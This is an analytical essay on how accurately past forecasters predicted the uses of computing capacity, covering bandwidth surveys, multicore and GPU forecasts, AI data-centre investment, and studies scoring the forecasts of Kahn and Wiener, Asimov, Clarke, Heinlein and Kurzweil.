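All four forecasts were modest, and the more vivid forecast listed directly below each one did not come true. Only the vivid forecasts might have needed gigabit lines. A high-definition video call uses about 2 to 4 megabits a second each way, so many American homes could already make one in 2014. Many remote consultations during the pandemic were ordinary telephone calls.

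By the mid-2020s about a third of American broadband customers subscribed to a gigabit line, although one survey respondent had been "unwilling to believe" in any significant increase in capacity before 2025. But the average household moves about 700 gigabytes a month, roughly 0.2% of what a gigabit line could carry if it ran all the time.

### Why people started meeting by video

Opinion on video meetings was divided in 2014. One software executive wrote in Elon University's collection of anonymous answers that video conferencing had been "the killer app that will consume bandwidth" since the 1980s but seemed to be catching on slowly. Jerry Michalski, who ran a business network, called it "interesting but not compelling" in the university's collection of signed answers. Both views were reasonable, given that the Picturephone had appeared half a century earlier.

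The Covid-19 pandemic then closed offices and schools. Daily participants in Zoom meetings, counting a person once for every meeting, rose from 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. Microsoft Teams had 320 million monthly users by 2023. People kept meeting by video after offices reopened, and Americans still worked about a quarter of their paid days at home. Airlines carried more passengers in 2024 than in 2019, although one respondent had expected video meetings to ruin the travel industry.

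The pandemic created conditions for video meetings and remote medical consultations that faster lines could not. A video meeting needs other people willing to meet that way, and in March 2020 nearly everyone in an office job became willing at once. Remote consultations also depended on payment rules. Medicare had paid for them mainly when the patient lived in a rural area and went to an approved clinic. The government suspended those limits, and the number of remote visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020.

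The survey's forecast of video meetings was good, and no respondent could have been expected to predict when a pandemic would occur. But the forecast does not show that the respondents understood what was holding video meetings back. Most of them thought it was bandwidth or picture quality.

Virtual reality had money and publicity behind it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, lost more than $60 billion on its virtual and augmented reality division between 2020 and 2024. Andrew Chen, a computer scientist at Minnesota State University Moorhead, had given a good reason for doubt in one of the longer answers Pew Research Center published. He expected headsets to get "great popular press" but not to become common, because they interfere with moving around.

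### What the themes left out

The biggest omission was the AI chatbot. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and had hundreds of millions of weekly users by 2025, but none of the seven themes covers conversing with a machine or having it write. Individual respondents came closer. Michael Wollowski imagined a digital assistant, based on IBM's question-answering system Watson, that was "at once an attorney, a physician, a teacher". An Australian lecturer described software that would turn dictation into news, academic or narrative prose and learn the user's preferences.

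The survey's format may explain part of the gap. Another of its eight questions asked about AI, robots and jobs, so some people probably saved their thoughts on AI for that one. The question about killer applications also asked specifically about bandwidth. A conversation with a chatbot uses very little bandwidth, and the capacity that made it possible was mostly processing in data centres.

The themes also missed short-video feeds such as TikTok, which launched outside China in 2017. Jason Hong of Carnegie Mellon University predicted "some new kind of entertainment, possibly including new kinds of social media", but that description would fit almost anything.

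Recall is hard to measure because no neutral list of important new uses exists for these years. A short list might include video meetings, remote consultations, health monitors, short-video feeds and AI chatbots. The themes covered three of these five, or 60%, but adding or removing one item would change the figure considerably.

Well-known experts did no better than the others. Paul Saffo, a Silicon Valley forecaster, wrote that "smartphones will disappear rapidly". Vint Cerf, who helped design the Internet, expected people to download video and play it later, except for live events. Odlyzko had made the same mistake about streaming.

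### Refusing to guess

Some respondents were sure that new uses would come but would not name any. Joel Halpern, an engineer at Ericsson, wrote, "To pretend we know what those applications will be is a mistake." He added that such applications had mostly appeared in areas nobody had anticipated. William Schrader, who co-founded the first commercial Internet provider, said that nobody, including him, could imagine the new applications.

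Halpern was right that something completely new would appear, and chatbots fit his description well. But he underestimated how much people can foresee. Video meetings and remote consultations were both on the list, and experts had been predicting them for decades. Howard Rheingold, a writer on online communities, asked in the same survey who could have foreseen YouTube, although Odlyzko had come close to doing so. Halpern also overestimated the growth in capacity. He expected "several orders of magnitude", but American home connections became roughly 30 times faster, or about one and a half orders of magnitude.

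A forecaster who names no uses, as in Olsen's supposed remark about home computers, has a recall of zero and an undefined precision. Avoiding false predictions this way would have been worth a lot to anyone about to invest in headsets, but it would not have helped a hospital. A hospital that took the list seriously in 2014 could have trained its doctors in remote consultations years before it needed them, and would have lost little by ignoring the predictions about holograms.

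David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT who worked on the early Internet, gave a better answer than the enthusiasts or Halpern. He wrote that video, which was nothing new, would remain the main driver of demand for bandwidth. He expected new applications but doubted that faster lines would make them possible, except perhaps on mobile phones. Video still takes up most of the traffic, short-video feeds grew up on phones, and chatbots needed hardly any bandwidth. Clark did not say what the new applications would be, but he saw that the survey was about the wrong kind of capacity.

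## Parallel processors, from graphics to neural networks

The data-centre chips used for ChatGPT descend from chips that draw video-game graphics. Around 2005, processor makers could no longer add processing power in a form that sped up every program, so they had to work out what people would do with a lot more of it.

### Why chips gained cores

For decades, each new processor ran existing programs faster because it had a faster clock and so took more steps each second. Nobody had to forecast what the extra speed would be used for. The industry saying "Andy giveth, and Bill taketh away" meant that Bill Gates's software soon used up whatever speed Andy Grove's Intel supplied.

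*The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004) explained to programmers why this had stopped. If the trend before 2003 had continued, Intel would have been selling 10-gigahertz chips by early 2005. Instead it was selling 3.4-gigahertz chips and had just given up on 4, because faster clocks made chips draw too much power, leak current and overheat. Intel also cancelled its next desktop chip, Tejas (eWeek), which would reportedly have drawn about 100 watts (CRN, *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*).

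Designers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they used them to add cores. Each core is a separate processor, and several can work on parts of a program at once. But programmers have to divide up the work, and some of it can't be divided. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, including 10 seconds for steps that must happen in order. Two cores cut the time to 10 + 45 = 55 seconds. A hundred cores cut it to 10.9 seconds, and no number of cores can get it below 10.

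Most programs of the time used only one core, so buyers had little reason to want more. In slides from his 2008 talk *The Parallel Revolution Has Started*, the Berkeley computer scientist David Patterson gave the common objection as "Who needs 100 cores to run M/S Word?" He took it seriously, and pointed out that the companies that had specialised in parallel computers, including Danny Hillis's Thinking Machines, had all failed. He warned that if software could not use the new cores, people would replace a computer only when it wore out.

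### Intel's list

Pradeep Dubey, an engineer at Intel, had offered an answer in February 2005 in *Recognition, Mining and Synthesis Moves Computers to the Era of Tera*. He cited an estimate by the University of California at Berkeley that the world had produced about five exabytes of new information in 2002, and argued that computers needed to understand what they stored. He divided this work into three parts. Recognition builds a mathematical model from examples, such as scans of a kind of tumour. Mining searches for new instances of the model, such as the same kind of tumour in another patient's scan. Synthesis creates an instance that does not exist yet, such as the tumour after chemotherapy.

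About two-thirds of the uses Dubey described are now common. Software reads medical scans, screens job applicants, plans shops' stock and spots people or objects in security camera footage. Games simulate the paths of light in real time, which in 2005 took hours for each frame of a film. People can search their photographs for a face, or see how they might look when older. Dubey also expected computers to collect news, pictures and video to suit each person's interests, much as social media feeds do. His ideas for predicting the outcome of company takeovers and simulating how a job candidate would behave at work have had little success.

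Dubey suggested that people might enjoy seeing one film star in another's part. In 2017 a Reddit user started posting videos made this way that put actresses' faces into pornography, and deepfakes got their name from these posts. Dubey had foreseen the technique and its use on film stars, but he mentioned no harmful uses.

### Thirteen patterns from Berkeley

In December 2006 Krste Asanović, Patterson and colleagues published *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*. They expected chips with hundreds or thousands of simple cores. Since they could not know which programs would matter, they looked for types of calculation that many programs share. They took seven from scientific computing and added six from fields such as databases, games and machine learning (Feldman, *Our Manycore Future*, 2007). The thirteen include arithmetic on dense matrices (full grids of numbers), searches through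 networks of links, and the simple logical operations that scramble data in encryption.

People kept asking Patterson and his colleagues what could need 128 cores on a laptop. In *Confronting Parallelism*, a 2007 interview in the trade publication HPCwire, he said the question reminded him of the 640K saying and the legend of a patent examiner who resigned because everything had been invented. He added that "the most exciting software has yet to be written". This was only a statement of confidence, but his laboratory then chose five areas to work on: personal health, image search, music and hearing, speech, and web browsing.

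That list was good. The group wanted a phone or laptop to write a meeting diary that identified each speaker, assist a hearing aid, and produce three-dimensional sound in earbuds. Meeting software now writes transcripts, and Apple's earbuds do the other two. But none of these needed a laptop with 100 ordinary cores, and speech software often does its heaviest computing in a data centre.

Feldman, who edited HPCwire, came closer than either group to predicting what the new computing capacity would be used for. He wrote that the next killer application might be "a personal multimedia synthesizer", and that word processors would need speech recognition, better translation and some analysis of meaning. Programs that make pictures and video on request fit the first description, and word processors with built-in language models fit the second.

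### What NVIDIA expected

A graphics chip works out the colour of millions of pixels many times a second. The arithmetic is similar for each pixel, so designers gave the chip many small processors that work at the same time. In 2007 NVIDIA, the leading maker of these chips, released CUDA, a set of tools that let people program them in a version of the common programming language C.

In February NVIDIA (2007) suggested three uses: analysing seismic data to find oil, biology research, and financial modelling. In June NVIDIA (2007) published six customer examples, with the speed-up each customer had achieved.

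| Example | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Seismic data | 66 to 100 times |
| Mobile phone antennas | 45 times |
| Movement of molecules | 240 times |
| Nerve cells | 100 times |
| Magnetic resonance scans | 245 to 415 times |
| Clouds | 50 times |

Scientists and engineers still run most of these calculations on graphics chips, so the forecast's precision was close to 100%. NVIDIA was describing what its customers already did, so high precision was to be expected. The nerve cell calculations simulated biological cells, and neither announcement mentions the artificial neural networks that later made NVIDIA one of the most valuable companies in the world.

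### Mining and neural networks

The first big surprise was cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin's network, which started in 2009, pays whoever first finds a number that, when a fixed formula scrambles it together with a batch of transactions, gives a result below a set target. The only method is to guess and check. No guess depends on another, so a graphics chip can test many at once, and miners were using them by 2010. Specialised chips took over Bitcoin mining within a few years, but miners of other currencies, above all Ethereum, bought so many graphics cards in 2017 and 2021 that gamers struggled to find any. In 2021 NVIDIA limited the mining speed of some of its cards. Most of this demand ended in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

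Neural networks were a much older idea that had lacked processing power and data. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called weights. Training means giving it examples, measuring its errors and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce them. Most of the work is multiplying grids of numbers, and a graphics chip can do thousands of the individual multiplications at once, just as it can colour thousands of pixels.

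Researchers had trained neural networks on graphics chips before 2012. That year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to identify what photographs showed. They trained it on 1.2 million pictures for five or six days, using two NVIDIA graphics cards sold for games. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, against 26.2% for the next-best entry. Within a few years, most work on recognising images and speech used this method.

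The table gives six uses of parallel chips that had become important by 2026, and whether each group named them between 2005 and 2008.

| Use | Intel | Berkeley's five areas | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics for games | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scientific and medical simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognising speech and images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommending things to read, watch or buy | Yes | No | No |
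| Generating text, pictures and video | Pictures and video only | No | No |
| Cryptocurrency mining | No | No | No |

Intel's recall was 67%, or 83% if pictures and video count as a hit, while the other two had 33%. Berkeley's thirteen patterns, unlike its five areas, covered both surprises, since mining scrambles data and neural networks run on dense matrix arithmetic. But the patterns were broad enough to cover almost any program, so they could not be used to predict which programs would matter.

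Dubey predicted the right category of use but was wrong about the method, the chip and the scale. He expected recognition, mining and synthesis to need different techniques, such as better indexes for mining and simulated physics for synthesis, but neural networks turned out to do all three. He also expected the work to run on Intel processors with up to 256 cores. Intel's main attempt at such a chip, Larrabee, never went on sale as a graphics product, and the company later abandoned the supercomputer chips derived from it.

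Patterson told his audience to expect the number of cores to double every two years. A good desktop had four cores in 2008, so at that rate it would have 2,048 by 2026, but most laptops have between 8 and 24. The number of small processors on graphics chips did double about every two years, from 128 on NVIDIA's 2007 chip to 16,896 on its H100 of 2022.

Dubey wanted to bring a trillion calculations a second to ordinary computers. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations, which would have taken one of those computers about 10,000 years. Others at Intel foresaw that much of the work would move to data centers. Justin Rattner, the company's technology chief, expected "mega data centers with more than a million servers" to run people's software within a decade (Intel, 2006). By 2013 Microsoft had about a million servers, though spread over many sites.

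### A trillion times more computation

Dubey and Patterson asked what people would do with chips perhaps a hundred times as powerful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who later worked at OpenAI, imagined a far larger increase in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), in which a fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016. ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude, a factor of ten.) Researchers would have the ideas of 2020 but could train one system with 10³⁵ calculations instead of 10²³. He described five projects they might try.

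| Project | What it would involve | Nearest real work by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | A network the size of a human brain that learns 30,000 video games, predicts text and video, and chats with billions of people | Chatbots, and training on large sets of tasks with automatic scores |
| Amp(GPT-7) | A huge language model that splits up tasks and passes the parts to copies of itself | AI agents |
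| Crystal Nights | Evolving intelligent creatures in a simulated world | Small experiments only |
| Skunkworks | Automatic search through engineering designs, tested in simulation | Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, and AI-designed proteins |
| Neuromorph | A simulated human brain, adjusted until it behaves intelligently | A simulation of a fruit fly's brain |

Amp(GPT-7) is the closest match. Kokotajlo imagined the model searching the web, clicking on pages, writing its own functions and choosing which to call. It would keep notes for its future self and a text file stating its goal. Coding agents now do nearly all of this, including reading a file of standing instructions when they start work. For training, he proposed running 50,000 versions of the system, keeping the best and repeating this 50,000 times. AI developers instead mostly use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights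 to make successful attempts more likely. He had assigned that method to OmegaStar.

Three of his five projects therefore resemble what developers did, a better result than most such lists. It helped him that the idea of splitting a task among copies of a model was already circulating and that programmers were already building small tools on GPT-3. He extended things that already worked a little, as Bolt Beranek and Newman had done with network mail.

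By outside estimates, the largest training runs of 2025 used about a thousand times as many calculations as GPT-3, far short of the trillion times in the thought experiment. Agents arrived early partly because researchers kept finding better methods, which the thought experiment had ruled out. Their arrival therefore does not settle his main question, whether 10³⁵ calculations and the ideas of 2020 would be enough for AI that changed the world as much as the industrial revolution. He put the chance at 90%. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting model he was responding to, had put it at about 50%.

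One reader commented that forecasters usually pick a future technology and ask how much computation it needs. Kokotajlo instead started with a fixed amount of computation and asked what people could build with it. This makes it harder to overlook an easier or better use of the same computation. Moore had reasoned in much the same way from the falling price of components.

### Data centres for AI

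Technology companies are now making the largest bet so far on future demand for computing. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres that would draw 10 gigawatts, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested about $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and early in 2026 planned to invest more than $600 billion that year.

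The plans assume that developers will train larger models and that people and businesses will use far more of the models' output, especially through agents, which may run for hours on a single request. The named uses are often much more ambitious. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that 10 gigawatts might let AI find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on Earth. He gave no calculation linking either use to that amount of power. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that AI data centres would need $5.2 trillion of investment by 2030, but its scenarios ranged from $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion, depending largely on how useful businesses found AI.

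Measured demand has grown very fast. Google's AI systems processed 9.7 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) in April 2024, 480 trillion in April 2025 and 1,300 trillion a month by October 2025. Token counts are open to the objection Odlyzko made about Internet traffic, that volume is a poor measure of value. Google's total also includes the summaries it puts above search results, whether or not users want them.

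The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on running models for users. This demand for computing depends on investors continuing to pay for research, as well as on what people do with the products.

Investors have already made the opposite mistake of underestimating demand. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that was cheap to train. NVIDIA lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because shareholders expected developers to need fewer chips, but its sales kept rising all year.

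AI chips had customers waiting for them at the end of 2025, unlike the unlit fibre of 2001. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that November that he might have chips in storage that he could not plug in, for lack of powered buildings. If demand does fall short, later users will get less from the leftover chips than they did from the telephone companies' fibre, because an AI chip is out of date in about five years, while fibre that nobody needed in 2001 was still good a decade later.

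## What the scored lists of old forecasts show

Nobody can yet score the forecasts behind the new data centres, but researchers have scored several long lists of older forecasts item by item. The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who later co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that studied the long-term future. The book lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely before the end of the century.

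### The hundred innovations of 1967

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the list with the help of eight experts, who graded every entry separately. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes their scale. Predictions that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant that something might still happen, a 4 meant a plain miss, and a 5 meant that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking.

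Albright averaged the eight grades and counted an entry as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. This was a fairly strict test. If six judges gave an entry a 2 and the other two gave it a 3, it averaged 2.25 and failed, although three-quarters of the judges thought it had come true.

The judges rated about 45% of the entries correct. Albright sorted the entries into nine fields, including aerospace, defence, health and materials. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. The judges gave some of their worst grades to the forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

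Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, and continued to. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which kept the trends going. Kahn and Wiener could extend these trends for decades, as Moore had done two years earlier, but they had no such trend to extend for hibernation.

Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the entries on their list of a hundred "very likely" innovations. Muehlhauser, who studied old forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compared this with their second list, of 25 less likely innovations. The book describes these as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means a chance of between 17% and 83%, so the "very likely" innovations must each have been given a chance above 83%.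 That was about right for computing and far too high for everything else. Kahn and Wiener did write that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser thinks they meant its broad scenarios and not this list.

### Were these forecasts of use?

The 80% figure is the strongest evidence against the idea that forecasts about computing are usually wrong. Whether it is also good evidence about forecasts of uses depends on what the entries predicted. The table lists eight of them in shortened form, each with a verdict for the year 2000 that is separate from the grades Albright's judges gave.

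| Entry | Kind of forecast | By 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication worldwide | Capacity | Right |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Adoption | Right |
| Satellites that broadcast directly to homes | Capability | Right |
| Pagers, and perhaps two-way pocket phones | Capability | Right |
| Automatic credit and banking in real time | Use | Right |
| Home computers that run the household and communicate with the outside world | Use | Half right |
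| Video telephones at home and at work | Use | Wrong |
| Automated grocery and department stores | Use | Wrong |

The first three rows were among the four entries that the judges rated highest, and they contain little about what people would do with the technology. The four forecasts of use did worse. Banks already kept accounts on computers in 1967, so automatic banking extended an existing use. Automated shops were technically feasible by 2000, but few shoppers wanted them. Eight entries are too few to be conclusive, and other people might classify some of them differently, but the 80% seems to reflect mainly forecasters' ability to predict how the technology would develop.

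It is also hard to say how impressive the 80% is because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same hundred innovations for comparison. Some entries took little foresight. Large American firms had been buying computers since the 1950s, so by 1967 it was easy to predict that business would use them everywhere.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology, which include social consequences as well as uses, were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This suggests that the gap in accuracy is not unique to computing.

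### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a larger study. He had been arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that people are very bad at predicting that far ahead. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted forecasters who had thought about technology but were not famous for being right. He remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three" and looked up their names: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

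The research firm Arb Research collected about a third of the three men's non-fiction and pulled out every prediction it could find. Hired scorers marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, counting near misses as ambiguous. They also noted whether it was about what technology could do or how technology would affect the economy or culture. Karnofsky used the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and left out the ambiguous ones when he calculated the percentage correct.

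The first two columns of the table below separate predictions about technology alone from the rest. The last column shows the overall score if every ambiguous prediction counts as wrong.

| Forecaster | Technology alone | Economy and culture | All, ambiguous left out | All, ambiguous counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% | 32% | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 51% | 40% | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 41% | 19% | 32% | 28% |
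| All three | 51% | 35% | 44% | 37% |

Karnofsky judged Asimov's forecasts impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and called the record as a whole "fine". In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground.

All three writers predicted technology alone more accurately than its effects, the same pattern Wise had found for an earlier period. The columns do not correspond exactly to capability and use. For example, Karnofsky put Asimov's telephone screen under technology, although that forecast was about what people would do with the device.

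The study has several weaknesses. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually filled in the average for that author's dated predictions. Scorers judged the difficulty of each prediction in hindsight. One reader objected that writers whose ideas about the future soon looked silly might never have joined the Big Three, so choosing those three may favour good forecasters after all.

The scores also depend on who gives them. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had AI models extract and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of them matched predictions in Arb's set, and the model gave seven of the ten the same score as Arb. Where the scores differed, the model's were generally harsher. Two human scorers might not have agreed much more often. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's.

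### From 86% to 7%

Dan Luu, a software engineer, came to a much harsher conclusion in the same year. He scored the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists as written. Many were too vague, or looked too far ahead, to score. Of those he could score, the business writer Patrick Dixon got 10% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, though he scored Kaku on only about half of one book.

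Kurzweil is the one forecaster whom both Luu and Karnofsky discussed. His record looks very different depending on who scored it.

| Scorer | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 made since the 1990s | 86% right or nearly right |
| Volunteers, 2013 | Made in 1999 about 2009 | About as many true as false |
| Volunteers, 2020 | Made in 1999 about 2019 | 52% false, and nearly three times as many false or weakly false as true or weakly true |
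| Luu, 2022 | 59 from a list on Wikipedia | 7% right |

The lists only partly overlap, which accounts for some of the difference. Karnofsky relied on the two volunteer projects and called Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objected to how Karnofsky had read the second. Its volunteers graded 105 predictions from 1 (true) to 5 (false) and could skip any they liked, so adding up all their votes gave more weight to the predictions that more people had graded. When Luu averaged the grades for each prediction, 3 of the 105 rounded to "true" and 32 to "false".

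Luu was right about the votes, but his method is strict toward the forecaster because an average only rounds to "true" if the volunteers were almost unanimous. Most of the 105 predictions fell between "true" and "false".

### Why the scores differ

Luu and Karnofsky disagreed partly because they looked at different forecasters. Luu thought many of the "right" scores in Arb's data were too generous, but he still expected Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein to score well above the futurists he had reviewed. Treating ambiguous predictions more strictly lowers the three writers' combined score only from 44% to 37%, as the table above shows, still far above Dixon's 10%. So the choice of forecasters probably matters more than how strictly ambiguous predictions are scored. Luu's futurists made their living from bold visions of the future, and several assumed that exponential growth in one field would soon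 transform every other.

Arb and Luu also handled vague claims differently. Arb scored as right a prediction that society "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster human creativity. Luu would not have scored it, because a statement that something may happen is true whether or not it does. Counting such statements as correct raises a forecaster's score without showing foresight.

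Other vague claims predict something but don't specify what would make them right. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb first scored this forecast as right, apparently because of autopilots and a military command aircraft. A reader pointed out that no central computer flies the planes, and Arb changed the score to ambiguous, though the reader thought the forecast was simply wrong.

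*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be operating at some point between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in the 1970s if "wide access" means thousands of users, but it was decades too early if it means billions.

A third difference arose because some predictions came true late. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2009 people would wear computers that monitored their bodies, identified them automatically and gave them directions. In 2009 some athletes wore heart-rate monitors, and other people had satellite navigation on a phone or watch, but no common device did all three. By 2015 a smartwatch could measure its owner's pulse, pay in a shop and give directions.

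Luu scored this prediction as wrong because the date it gave had passed without the three functions it named. Under Arb's rules it would probably have been a near miss, which Karnofsky would have left out of the percentage. Someone who credits late arrivals, as a hospital or a regulator might, would count it as right. The same facts about watches could therefore lead to three different scores.

Several more of Kurzweil's predictions that Luu marked as wrong have since come true. Phones now translate calls, write captions for deaf people and ask unknown callers what they want. Blind people can point a phone at a page or a street and hear a description of it, and AI models make pictures and music. Counting the smartwatch, that makes six, which together with the four that Luu accepted gives 10 out of 59, or 17%. Kurzweil's low score is therefore partly due to timing, but most of his predictions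 for 2009 and 2019 still have not come true. For example, he expected that people would do most reading and writing without paper or keyboards, and that carbon nanotube computers would replace silicon ones.

### Whether experts do better

Luu thought that people who knew a field closely forecast it better. He compared his futurists with a few people he remembered as good forecasters, including Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon. Yegge published nine predictions about software in 2004, which Luu scored at 4.5 out of 9, or 50%. Luu also admired memos from the 1990s in which Microsoft's leaders described how the web browser could become more important than any operating system, though he found their timing too vague to score.

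This comparison is weak evidence. Luu chose the futurists from a list somebody else had made, but he chose the experts because he already thought they had been right, and acknowledged that this could bias the result. Yegge also mostly predicted five to ten years ahead, while the Kurzweil predictions reached up to twenty. People who know a field well may avoid predicting the distant future.

The broader studies find less of an advantage for experts. Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined judgments made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but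 not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise seems to help with some questions, but nobody has properly tested whether it helps in forecasting the uses of computers.

Military technology is a more encouraging case. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, called the accuracy of forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020 "respectably high". Karnofsky puts it at 76% and mentions another study that found 37%. He adds that neither number means much without a sense of how difficult the predictions were. For example, a forecaster could score very well by predicting only that armies will keep improving their sensors.

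### Uses that nobody listed

All of these studies measured precision. None measured recall, which would have needed an independent list of the uses that became important.

The seven home uses that at least a third of American users reported to the Census Bureau in 1997 can serve as a rough list of that kind. One of Kahn and Wiener's hundred entries covers instant mail, news and library material sent over wires, and another is the home computer that runs the household. If running the household includes keeping its records, they named four of the seven uses thirty years ahead, a recall of 57%. They missed games, word processing and office work at home.

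That is a good result for 1967, but it covers only the home. A list of what offices or criminals did with computers would give a different figure. Kahn and Wiener foresaw one threatening use, the pervasive surveillance of individuals and organisations. They had no entry for computer viruses, which were causing damage around the world by 2000, or for network fraud. These omissions did not lower Albright's score, because his judges graded only the entries on the list.

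## Why uses are harder to foresee than capacity

The scored lists suggest that forecasts of technology did fairly well and forecasts of its uses did worse. Writers on economics, management, law and biology have explained this difference in different ways, but no explanation covers every case. For example, the best explanation for why video meetings arrived late cannot explain why network mail came as a surprise.

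### Missing complements

The patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser. They explained that light had never mattered to telephone calls, so the invention had little bearing on the company's business (Nathan Rosenberg, *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, 1996). Their mistake was understandable, because a laser was no use for telephone calls without glass fibre to carry its light, and the fibre of the early 1960s was not good enough. To foresee this use, they would have had to predict a second invention and then think of combining the two. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, laid in 1988, carried 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 on the best transatlantic telephone cable in 1966.

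Rosenberg adds that a new technology usually arrives in a crude state. ENIAC had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a huge room, and the market for machines like that probably was small. People who expected few sales overlooked how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. (Rosenberg illustrates this with the Watson quotation, which he took to be genuine, but his point does not depend on it.) Engineers also underestimate improvement. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences calculated that a gas turbine for aircraft would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Anyone who trusted the committee's capability forecast would also have failed to foresee the uses of the jet airliner.

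Missing complements explain well why forecasters named some uses correctly but dated them too early. Home banking waited for modems, web pages on phones waited for better phones, and video meetings waited until enough people were willing to hold them. But missing complements do not explain why the ARPANET's planners still expected little of network mail in 1971, when users had almost everything they needed for it, including terminals, mailbox programs and colleagues on the network. Nor do they explain why Gordon Bell gave up recording his life, even though he had the camera, disks and software he needed.

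### The work left to users

Users have to create some of the complements themselves. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, call this work co-invention. It includes writing new programs, changing people's jobs and sometimes changing how a company deals with its customers.

One forecast got the timing wrong. In the late 1980s, large organisations ran their accounts, reservations and stock control on mainframes, big central computers that only specialists could reprogram. Technologists wanted to split this work between servers, which would keep the data, and the personal computers on people's desks. They expected a quick move because the new arrangement seemed to combine the power of mainframes with the ease of use of personal computers.

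Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 American computer centres that were using a mainframe in 1989, in most cases until 1994. If the technologists were right, the organisations with the most complicated systems should have switched early, because their staff were the least happy with the mainframe. If co-invention was the obstacle, those organisations should have switched last. The evidence supported co-invention, and did not support two popular explanations, that suppliers had trapped their customers and that computer departments were protecting their own jobs. At first the switch only slowed the growth in the total power of the mainframes in use.

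Factories had taken even longer to adopt electricity. Rosenberg reports that a quarter of American factories used electric power in 1910 and three-quarters 20 years later. Owners had laid out the older plants around a steam engine or a water wheel and did not want to scrap buildings that still worked, so the early adopters were mainly new industries building their first factories.

Co-invention explains why firms in the 1950s found it easier to put payroll on their computers than to improve management decisions. It also explains why the spreadsheet spread so fast, since one manager could start using VisiCalc without anyone else having to change. But the systems that Bresnahan and Greenstein examined did jobs that computers had done for decades, so their results show why a use can arrive late but do little to explain why forecasters leave one out altogether.

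### Uses that come from users

People find it hard to see a new use for a familiar thing. In 1935 the psychologist Karl Duncker published experiments in which solving a problem meant using an everyday object in an unusual way, such as bending a paper clip into a hook. People were much less likely to think of the hook if they had just seen the clip holding papers together. Later experiments confirmed the effect and showed that it wears off with time.

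Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, concluded from such work that ordinary customers are poor guides to very new products. In *Lead Users* (1986), he proposed asking people who already have a need that most of the market will have months or years later. These lead users would benefit greatly from a solution, so they often build one themselves.

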